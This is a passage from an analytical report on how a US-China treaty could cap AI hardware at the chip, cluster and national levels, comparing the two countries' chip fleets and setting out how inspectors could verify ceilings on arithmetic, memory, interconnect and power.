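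Companies can change who uses a rented chip within minutes, so a total based on use would need detailed records from cloud companies. Ownership changes more slowly, but an American total based on ownership would include chips that Chinese customers were using. The cautious solution would be to count each rented chip against both its owner's country and its user's country. This would overcount some chips, as SALT II overcounted some missiles, but each side's total would include every chip it owned or used.

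### Using two or three levels together

A treaty could combine limits at all three levels, since each leaves a different gap. The table compares three illustrative designs, which use a chip ceiling of 21,000 TPP, a cluster ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a national total of one million.

| Levels limited | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | National total (H100-equivalents) | Largest training run in one year (operations) |
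| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip and country | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^28 |
| Chip and cluster | 10,000 | No limit | 3 × 10^26 |
| Cluster and country | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^26 |

The last column assumes that a party trains at full speed for the whole year and doesn't spread one run over several clusters. A party with many clusters could violate the second assumption, so the cluster ceiling depends on a good test for joint workloads.

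Limits on clusters and countries cap both the size of a single run and the size of the fleet. Adding a chip ceiling would change none of the figures, because the other two ceilings already apply to the combined arithmetic of all the chips. Chip ceilings make more sense in export control, because the seller knows a chip's specifications at the time of sale, but the buyer decides later which cluster to put it in.

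The January 2026 export rule sets per-chip ceilings and also limits the quantity exported to half of American purchases. Because the quantity limit is a ratio, permitted exports double if American purchases double. The law firm Pillsbury describes the limit as applying to each product separately, so a second eligible chip model brings its own allowance. A ratio might suit two governments that mainly want to keep their fleets in proportion, but it wouldn't keep either fleet below a fixed size.

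Limits at more levels don't necessarily restrict more properties of the hardware. Besides the national allocations, the AI Diffusion Rule had a yearly limit for some recipients and required advance notice of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 202 H100s. It also barred certain companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of listed countries, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. All these limits used TPP, so a country could have filled its allocation with memory-rich chips.

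A limit on shares like the 25% rule could be useful in a treaty. For example, each party might be allowed one million H100-equivalents, with no more than 100,000 of them in clusters above 10,000. Each could then keep a few large clusters for science or industry but would have to spread the other 900,000 across smaller ones. SALT II set a similar sublimit on missiles with several warheads. The treaty would still need to cap the size of the large clusters, because otherwise a party could put all 100,000 into a single machine.

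The best level for a cap also depends on the hardware resource. Capping arithmetic is useful for both clusters and countries. Memory capacity within a cluster affects how large a model it can train, while a country's total memory affects how many people it can serve. A treaty that capped only the national total would let a party concentrate its memory in a few clusters and train very large models there. If it capped only clusters, a party could serve any number of users by building more of them. Total memory bandwidth matters mainly at the national level, because it limits how much text a country can generate.

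Interconnect bandwidth is hard to limit with a national total. Eight thousand H100s have 7.2 million GB/s of built-in links between them whether they form one machine or 1,000 separate servers, but only the single machine is well suited to training a very large model. A ceiling on interconnect should therefore apply within clusters. For example, a treaty could limit the links between chips to 400 GB/s in any cluster above a certain size. DeepSeek trained V3 with links of that speed, so such a ceiling would probably make large training runs less efficient but not prevent them.

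## How would the same ceilings bind on Chinese and American fleets?

Whatever ceilings a treaty set, they would apply to very different American and Chinese fleets. The American fleet is several times larger. Chinese chips each do less arithmetic, so a Chinese fleet needs more memory, interconnect bandwidth and electricity to do the same amount of arithmetic as an American one.

### The two fleets in late 2026

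Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share depends on how one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, counting by owner and excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures capacity in gigawatts, which raises the share to about 11% because Chinese-owned chips use more electricity per operation.

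Absolute totals are uncertain and soon out of date. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It puts the world total at about 20 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which is more than that world total.

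Most of Nvidia's chips in use are still from the Hopper generation (such as the H100) or its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia has begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of the July quarter. Google's TPUs are the largest alternative. About 800,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. AMD and Amazon are much smaller, at 226,000 and 221,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

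Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of its 2026 output is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, for a three-year total of about 1.6 million. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and compete with Huawei for memory.

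HBM limits Huawei's production more than anything else does, and it explains the odd mix of chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory similar to the LPDDR found in phones and laptops
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, an older chip, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM

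Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers supply to Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

### American chips in Chinese hands

China also has a lot of American hardware. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

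Legal sales under the January 2026 export rule could add up to a million chips to China's fleet, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). A million H200s would have more arithmetic and memory bandwidth than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Few had arrived by the spring, when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stalled. One reason to expect fewer than a million is that Beijing reportedly approves some imports only if the buyer also orders Chinese chips, in a "70:30" ratio, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

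Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the number anywhere between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. If a treaty counted rented chips against the user's country as well as the owner's, they could add more to China's total than all the chips Huawei has made. Renting is also beginning in the other direction. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei would open its service to customers outside China on November 30.

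### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. If China's share is 11%, its chips would need a little over three gigawatts.

Two sites show the difference in efficiency. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and uses 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

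China may find it easier to supply the extra electricity, as Patel and colleagues argued. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* predicts that after 2030 the United States will face power bottlenecks that China won't.

### The leading chips compared

| | TPP | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect, both directions (GB/s) | Power per installed chip (kW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
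| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | 3,600 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 | 1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (2027) | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 2,200 | – |

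The GB200 and 910C figures come from Patel and colleagues' comparison, and most of the Rubin and 950-series figures come from Epoch AI. The 960DT is the version Huawei announced in September, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The power figures include each chip's share of server and network power but not building cooling. The 950DT's 1.8 kilowatts is a projection based on the building Huawei is adding at Horinger. Google's TPUv7, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, has slightly less arithmetic capacity than a GB200.

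Dividing each column by the chip's arithmetic gives the amount of each resource that comes with one H100-equivalent:

| Per H100-equivalent | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Power (kW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 | 3.4 | 900 | 1.5 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1.5 |
| GB200 | 76 | 3.2 | 713 | 0.8 |
| Rubin | 33 | 2.5 | 407 | – |
| Ascend 910C | 162 | 4.1 | 1,015 | 1.8 |
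| Ascend 950PR | 253 | 3.2 | 3,960 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 285 | 7.9 | 3,960 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | 285 | 9.5 | 2,178 | – |

Nvidia's newest chips have less memory, interconnect and power per unit of arithmetic than the H100, while Huawei's mostly have more. The gap is also widening. Relative to arithmetic, Nvidia's Rubin has less than half the memory capacity of the GB200, while Huawei's 950DT has 76% more than the 910C.

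The arithmetic column depends on the number format. Huawei's planned 960PR does two quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 16,000, but eight quadrillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 32,000. The Institute for Progress found that America's advantage in computing capacity produced in 2026 ranged from 21-fold to 49-fold depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips at 8 bits or 4, assuming no chip exports or smuggling to China.

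### The same national ceilings for both countries

Suppose that a treaty gives each country five ceilings, each set at the total for one million H100s. The American fleet consists of GB200s. The Chinese fleet has the mix of chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs made that year will be the 96 GB version. The calculation also assumes that the 950PR draws as much power as the 950DT. Each fleet grows with its mix of chips unchanged until it reaches a ceiling. These limits are illustrative, and no government or researcher has proposed them.

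| Ceiling | American fleet stops at (H100-equivalents) | Chinese fleet stops at (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic: one million H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Memory capacity: 80 million GB | 1,052,000 | 387,000 |
| Memory bandwidth: 3.35 million TB/s | 1,057,000 | 764,000 |
| Interconnect: 900 million GB/s | 1,263,000 | 319,000 |
| Power: 1.45 gigawatts | 1,822,000 | 506,000 |

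The American fleet reaches the arithmetic ceiling first and so can use its whole arithmetic allowance, while the Chinese fleet reaches the interconnect ceiling first, at less than a third of the same allowance. Interconnect is better capped within clusters, though. Without a national cap on it, the Chinese fleet would reach the memory capacity ceiling first, at 387,000 H100-equivalents. It would then have 39% of the American fleet's arithmetic and 54% of its memory bandwidth.

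If only HBM counts toward the memory ceiling, the 950PR's slower memory is excluded. The Chinese fleet can then grow by 31%, to 506,000 H100-equivalents, at which point the power ceiling limits it instead of the memory ceiling. The parties could argue for a long time about what counts as HBM, because Huawei uses its own memory designs under its own brand names, including in the 950DT. A ceiling on memory above a set bandwidth would be harder to dispute.

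The American result is also close. If GB200s had 6% more memory, they would reach the memory ceiling before the arithmetic one. With Rubin chips, arithmetic would be the binding ceiling by a wide margin.

These gaps would probably widen during a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 production has 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM, and that it will have about nine times as much in 2028. If both countries had the same amount of memory, China would have 37% of the American arithmetic with 2026 chips and 11% with 2028 chips. The 2028 figures are shaky because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its Rubin Ultra will have.

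### A memory clause for small clusters

The same chips give a different pattern under a cluster limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory. The next table treats both numbers as fixed ceilings and calculates how many whole chips a cluster could contain, assuming that only HBM counts:

| Chip | Allowed by arithmetic alone | Allowed with the memory clause | Arithmetic left (H100-equivalents) |
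| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16.0 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9.0 |
| H20 | 107 | 13 | 1.9 |
| GB200 | 6 | 6 | 15.2 |
| Rubin | 1 | 1 | 8.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Ascend 950DT | 31 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | 31 | 31 | 15.7 |

The clause reduces the number of memory-rich chips, whichever country owns them. It cuts the number of H200s, many of which American companies own, almost in half. It cuts H20s, an American design made for Chinese buyers, the most. It doesn't reduce the number of Rubin, GB200 or H100 chips.

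The memory limit also doesn't apply to the 950PR if its memory isn't HBM. A cluster of 31 would have 3,968 GB, three times the limit. Rahman's simulations imply that training takes about 14 GB per billion parameters, so the cluster could train a model of roughly 280 billion parameters, although its slower memory would slow the training. If the clause covered all memory attached to an AI chip, the cluster could have only ten 950PRs.

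Chips can't be divided, which causes a smaller distortion. Two Rubins exceed the arithmetic limit, so a cluster can have only one and leaves 45% of its arithmetic allowance unused. A developer with weaker chips can get closer to the limit.

### Which ceilings would each side want?

A government gains most from a strict ceiling on a property where its rival is ahead. For China that property is arithmetic, above all arithmetic per chip. A ceiling of 21,000 TPP on every chip would exclude the GB200 and Rubin but allow the 910C, both versions of the 950 and the 960DT. American negotiators would have more reason to seek limits on power, on memory relative to arithmetic, and on the number of chips in one linked system.

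Huawei is strongest at linking many chips into one system. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in last year's CloudMatrix and 72 in Nvidia's current racks. On paper, one SuperPoD is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, and a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips to about 640. Liao's commentary on China's AI hardware, *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, concludes that "Huawei's real bet is interconnect". China would therefore probably resist a limit on interconnect more than any other.

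The wording of an interconnect limit would decide which side it hurt:

- A maximum of 576 chips in one linked system would rule out the SuperPoD but allow the largest system that Nvidia plans for Rubin Ultra.
- A maximum of 2,200 GB/s per chip would rule out Rubin, at 3,600, but allow the Ascend 950 and 960DT.

Networks with the same bandwidth figure can also perform differently. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that traffic between distant chips in Huawei's SuperPoD shares connections, so Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, which is not guaranteed between any two chips. A per-chip limit would therefore overstate what Huawei's links can do.

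A memory ceiling would bind on the United States first if it took effect tomorrow, because China has far less HBM in total. But China would need more memory than the United States to reach the same arithmetic, so the ceiling would hurt China more once its supply had caught up. Chinese negotiators might therefore accept a memory ceiling in 2026 that they would regret by 2030.

Product roadmaps complicate the other preferences in the same way. Huawei plans links of 4,400 GB/s for the Ascend 970 in 2028 and 8,000 GB/s for the 980 in 2029, so a per-chip bandwidth limit that favored China at signing could exclude Huawei's products two years later.

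### Ceilings on top of supply restrictions

The United States already restricts sales to China of HBM and the machines that make advanced chips. These restrictions would change the effect of an agreed ceiling.

The HBM restrictions mainly reduce the number of chips China can make. Suppose a ceiling left China room for two million more H100-equivalents. At its full 2026 rate of production, Huawei would fill that room in a little over two years, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are worth only about 121,000 H100-equivalents, and at that rate filling the room would take more than 16 years. At the rate Epoch AI projects for 2028, about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese memory alone, it would take two years.

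A ceiling that China can't reach for years wouldn't constrain it in the meantime, so American officials would have little reason to treat Chinese acceptance as a concession. Chinese officials could answer that permission to own hardware is of little use while the United States blocks the supply of parts. Both arguments have merit, and the obvious trade is for the United States to relax its supply restrictions in return for China accepting a ceiling that it would then reach.

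That trade would be risky for the United States because supply can respond quickly. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers and produces 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but legal imports could have a similar effect if Chinese factories could make enough processors. At that rate, China would fill the two million in about ten weeks. If China later left the treaty, the United States could stop selling memory but couldn't take back the chips.

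Selling HBM in installments no larger than the room left under the ceiling would reduce the risk. The supplier's records would also help check the total. This would work best in the next few years, since Chinese memory makers could supply much more HBM themselves by 2028.

Restrictions on chipmaking machines have a different effect, because they change the fleet's ratio of arithmetic to memory and power. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors in a square millimeter, while the best process in mass production at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a density lead of about two to one through 2030. Less dense chips do less arithmetic for the same memory and electricity, which is much of the reason the Chinese fleet reached the memory and power ceilings so early in the calculation above. An equal ceiling on power is therefore stricter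 for China as long as the United States keeps it from buying better chipmaking machines.

Huawei plans to escape this by stacking layers of processor circuits. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. If that works, its AI chips will have more arithmetic capacity per gigabyte of memory, and equal ceilings will fit them better.

Many people in Washington would oppose any such trade. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping the export controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China believes that the United States and its allies still hold the chokepoints that will determine who leads in AI, and wants Washington to use them more. On that view, a treaty that let China grow would give away an advantage the controls already secure. Tang and Tran point out that the United States hasn't settled whether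 it wants to cap China's capability, slow it down or only shape how it develops. A shared ceiling serves the first aim much better than the other two.

### Equal ceilings, equal cuts or equal effect

"Equal treatment" could mean several things, so the next table compares three agreements on arithmetic alone. It starts from 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States and four million in China. These are round numbers in about the ratio that Epoch AI found, not estimates of the current fleets.

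| Agreement | United States (millions) | China (millions) | American cut | Chinese cut | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 4 | – | – | 7.5 |
| Equal ceilings | 4 | 4 | 87% | 0% | 1 |
| Proportional cuts of half | 15 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Asymmetric ceilings | 12 | 4 | 60% | 0% | 3 |

Equal ceilings are simple, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved to them in SALT II, but their forces were of similar size. Equal ceilings on AI hardware would require the United States to disconnect most of its fleet while China gave up nothing. Ceilings high enough to spare the American fleet would not limit China for years.

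Proportional cuts reduce both fleets by the same share but leave China permanently behind. Neither government has published a position on how to divide a hardware cap, so China's view has to be inferred from its conduct elsewhere. It has stayed out of numerical limits on nuclear weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and it would probably object to a fixed ratio of AI hardware for the same reason. Its push to make its own chips also suggests that it plans to close the gap.

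Asymmetric ceilings could fall anywhere between these two, so negotiators would have the most room to bargain but the least guidance on where to settle. The asymmetry can also differ by property. In the London naval treaty, Japan accepted fewer cruisers and destroyers than the United States but got the same tonnage of submarines. A hardware treaty could likewise set equal ceilings on arithmetic and give China higher ones for memory and power.

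That last version aims at equal effect, meaning that both fleets could do the same work at their limits. In the earlier calculation, letting the Chinese fleet reach one million H100-equivalents would require a memory ceiling of 207 million GB instead of 80 million, and a power ceiling of 2.9 gigawatts instead of 1.45. The two fleets would then have equal arithmetic capacity, but China's would have 38% more memory bandwidth and could generate more text. If the parties equalized memory bandwidth instead, China would have to stop at about 722,000 H100-equivalents and would be behind in training. The parties would therefore have to choose which kind of work to equalize.

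Specifications also leave out software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. China could reasonably ask for a larger hardware allowance to make up for such problems. But Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could become competitive as more Chinese developers use it. If that happened after the treaty was signed, China would keep the extra hardware even though the software problems that justified it were gone.

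## What would it take to verify several ceilings at once?

Verifying a joint cap requires measuring every capped quantity, but one inspection can cover several of them. A single laboratory test of a chip can measure its arithmetic rate, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed, so a treaty that already counts and tests chips can add ceilings on memory with little extra work. The electricity supply and the network between servers take more work because inspectors have to examine them in the building where the chips are installed.

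The next table sketches an inspection plan for a cap on installed hardware. It is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

| Dimension | What inspectors measure | Where | What the owner reveals | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Number of chips of each model, times the tested rate | Data centers, warehouses and a laboratory | Location and size of each site, sample chips | Missed chips, unrepresentative samples |
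| Memory capacity and bandwidth | The same count, times the tested figures | The same places | Nothing further | Memory outside the chip's package |
| Interconnect | Link speed of each chip, plus cables, network cards and switches | A laboratory and each cluster | Layout of the network | New cabling after the visit |
| Power | Electricity supply and consumption | Site, server rack or chip | Consumption over time | Cooling and other equipment on the same meter |

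### Installed capacity and actual use

A joint cap mostly limits the hardware a party has, however that hardware is used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a limit on ownership is easier to verify than most rules about AI. The party declares what it owns, and the other side has to check for large undeclared clusters but doesn't have to find out what the chips are doing. A joint cap also requires testing the declared chips, because their number alone doesn't establish how much memory they have.

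A limit on use is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job and the software. At 90%, 1,000 H100s would do 10^24 operations in 13 days, and at 1% they would need more than three years. Counters built into the chips could measure use directly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments couldn't verify rules about data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

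### Counting and testing chips

Chip counting could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most other mechanisms in the survey need years of research first. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous.

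Chips could also report their locations. A chip would answer coded messages from servers at known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These checks would spare companies some visits, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

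For testing, the January 2026 US export rule offers a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves for China. The laboratory chooses a representative sample of each batch, so it doesn't have to test every chip. It confirms that four properties are at or below the figures in the license application:

- TPP
- Total DRAM bandwidth (DRAM is the usual type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it)
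- Interconnect bandwidth
- Capacity of the DRAM in the chip's package

The list leaves out peak power, which the applicant only has to declare.

Sampling works well against violations that are large enough to matter. Suppose an owner declares a batch of ordinary H100s, but 10% of the chips have extra memory. A random sample of 29 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however large the batch. If only 1% of the chips had extra memory, the laboratory would have to test about 300, but the owner would also gain much less. These figures hold only if the sample is random and the test always detects the extra memory.

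### A laboratory that both rivals accept

The export rule requires the laboratory to be independent of the companies in the transaction, but not of the US government. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party. It must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and it must be free of Chinese control. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke its qualification at any time and for any reason. China would hardly let such a laboratory assess Chinese hardware, and the United States would presumably reject a Chinese laboratory that operated under equivalent rules.

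The incentives would also differ under a treaty, because an exporter cooperates to make the sale, while a party to a treaty benefits from a low reading. Baker and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could collude with the owner, especially if both are from the same country, so inspectors couldn't rely on its data sheets alone. They could compare the chip with one whose performance they already know, or take samples apart layer by layer and scan the circuits. Scanning gives stronger evidence but exposes the design, which Nvidia and Huawei would both be reluctant to show a rival.

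Countries might find a neutral body easier to accept. Baker and colleagues think they may be more willing to trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment. But such a body might take longer to set up, and it would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

Another option is to follow START I, which required each side to exhibit every type of missile on its own territory, where the other side's inspectors could measure it. Inspectors from one country could choose sample chips from the other's data centers and test them there, with equipment that both sides had examined. The owner would keep the chips, but its rival would still learn how they perform.

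### Cables, switches and a prototype limit

A chip test shows how fast a chip can exchange data, but not how its owner has connected it. Inspectors would have to trace the cables and record the speed of each network card and switch. A cluster of 1,000 H100s built to DeepSeek's design, with eight chips and eight fast network cards per server, would have 1,000 cards to check. Inspectors could check them all in one visit, but technicians can change cables afterwards much more easily than they can replace chips, so a single inspection is weaker evidence about interconnect than about memory.

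A permanent restriction on the network would avoid this problem. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips keep their fast links to one another but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry users' questions and the answers to them, but it is too slow for the data exchange needed to train a model efficiently with other groups. They think minor changes to existing technology would make this possible without giving inspectors access to any code. Ansari rates restrictions built into the chips as speculative, but rates limiting cluster size with equipment outside the chips as achievable in the near term.

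In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, reported on a small prototype. They joined two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, and measured the traffic between them:

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
| --- | --- |
| Training a language model | About 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.0007 GB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.00001 GB/s on average |

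Training requires far more bandwidth between servers than generating text does, because the servers exchange adjustments to the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the effect for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 model. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of adjustments takes up 1.34 terabytes, and sending and receiving a set every ten seconds requires about 270 GB/s. A group of 72 chips that each generate 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, sends out only 0.0014 GB/s.

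They propose a limit of 0.001 GB/s for their own setup. At that speed, their servers would need 33 minutes to exchange the data they exchanged in one second of training at 2 GB/s. The monitor by itself only records use, but a device that enforced the limit would restrict capacity.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a starting point. Production services often spread much larger models over dozens of chips, which could change the traffic. Their monitor recorded traffic only every 15 seconds, and the legitimate step of loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeded the limit. The monitor also ran as software on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports. It did flag the training runs they designed to evade the limit, but they describe these tests as basic.

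The contrast may also be smaller for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left that question for later work.

### Metering power

A few standard meters can record the power consumption of a whole data center, according to Baker and colleagues, but their readings include cooling and every other machine in the building. To measure the chips alone, engineers might have to redesign servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply. Covering every data-center AI chip would take millions of devices. One meter per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. In either case, inspectors would have to look for cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

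A meter also records only how much of its capacity a site uses. If a treaty capped only consumption, a party could install twice the permitted number of chips, run half of them and keep the rest in reserve until it left the agreement. A cap on installed power would instead have to be based on the rated power of the chips, or on the most electricity that the site's grid connection and generators could supply.

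Power readings are a poor guide to what the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network traffic and other data, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise the job. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone.

### The inspection load of two nuclear treaties

START I had seven main ceilings and New START had three, but the number of inspections didn't fall in the same proportion:

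| | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main ceilings | 7 | 3 |
| Routine inspections allowed per year | 28 | 18 |
| Soviet or Russian sites open to inspection | About 70 | About 35 |
| Inspections per site per year | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The inspection workload seems to depend more on the number of sites than on the number of ceilings, though two treaties are not much evidence. START I's 28 inspections included 15 to check declared data, ten to count warheads and three at sites that a party had declared closed. New START let inspectors do both the data checks and the warhead counts in one visit to a missile base. Chip inspectors could likewise check arithmetic and memory in one visit.

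Throw-weight was more demanding to verify because the two sides needed measurements that missiles transmitted during test flights. START I generally required both sides to share these data and banned encrypting them. New START had no throw-weight ceiling and provided for exchanges of data on at most five test flights a year. In a hardware treaty, the ceilings on power and on the network between servers would be the ones that need separate data.

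START I also let American inspectors continuously monitor a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which New START did not. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. For the treaty's last six years, each country had to rely on other evidence, such as satellite images.

### More checks mean more false alarms

Suppose inspectors check five ceilings once each, every check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. A party that follows all the rules passes all five checks with probability 0.98^5 = 0.904, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%. If inspectors repeat the checks every quarter, that chance rises to 33% over a year. If they check five ceilings at each of 50 sites, they should expect an average of five false alarms per round.

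The parties could bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 2% by making each check lenient enough that its own rate falls to 0.4%. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, inspectors would have to tolerate readings up to 8.0% above each ceiling, compared with 6.2% for a single ceiling. Adding ceilings therefore makes each one slightly looser in practice.

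Errors often aren't independent, though. If inspectors counted the same racks twice, the totals for arithmetic, memory and interconnect would all be too high. If all five checks always failed together, the overall rate would stay at 2%.

Measurements can also corroborate one another. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that companies find it harder to under-report their training when a regulator compares several estimates. Inspectors could compare power readings with chip counts in the same way. At full load, 100,000 H100s draw about 145 megawatts, excluding cooling for the building. If the meters on the servers read 180 megawatts, the difference would be enough to power another 24,000 chips, and inspectors would have good reason to count again. They would learn less from a reading of 100 megawatts, because idle chips draw less power.

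People can disagree in good faith about such comparisons. Erben and colleagues note that two standard methods for estimating the computing used in training can give results that differ by up to a factor of two, which makes fraud harder to prove.

Inspectors could reduce false alarms by investigating only when at least two of the five checks fail. If errors are independent, an innocent party would be investigated only 0.4% of the time. This rule would work well for detecting extra chips, which raise all five totals, but less well for detecting substitution. If a party secretly replaced its H100s with H200s, only its memory capacity and bandwidth would rise. The same chip test measures both, so neither result independently confirms the other. To enforce a treaty meant to prevent substitution, inspectors would have to investigate after a single failed memory test.

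Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm with a request for an explanation rather than an accusation, then inspecting the suspicious site more closely. In extreme cases, the party might have to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The more ceilings a treaty has, the more often its inspectors would need the easier early steps.

### Undeclared hardware

These checks apply only to hardware that inspectors know about. A secret data center would evade all five ceilings, and adding another ceiling would not help inspectors find it.

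*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large such a site could be. Satellite images can usually reveal a site above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly through its cooling equipment, if the owner doesn't try to hide it. This threshold comes from a single study, in which software found every site above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed it, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Ownership records are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

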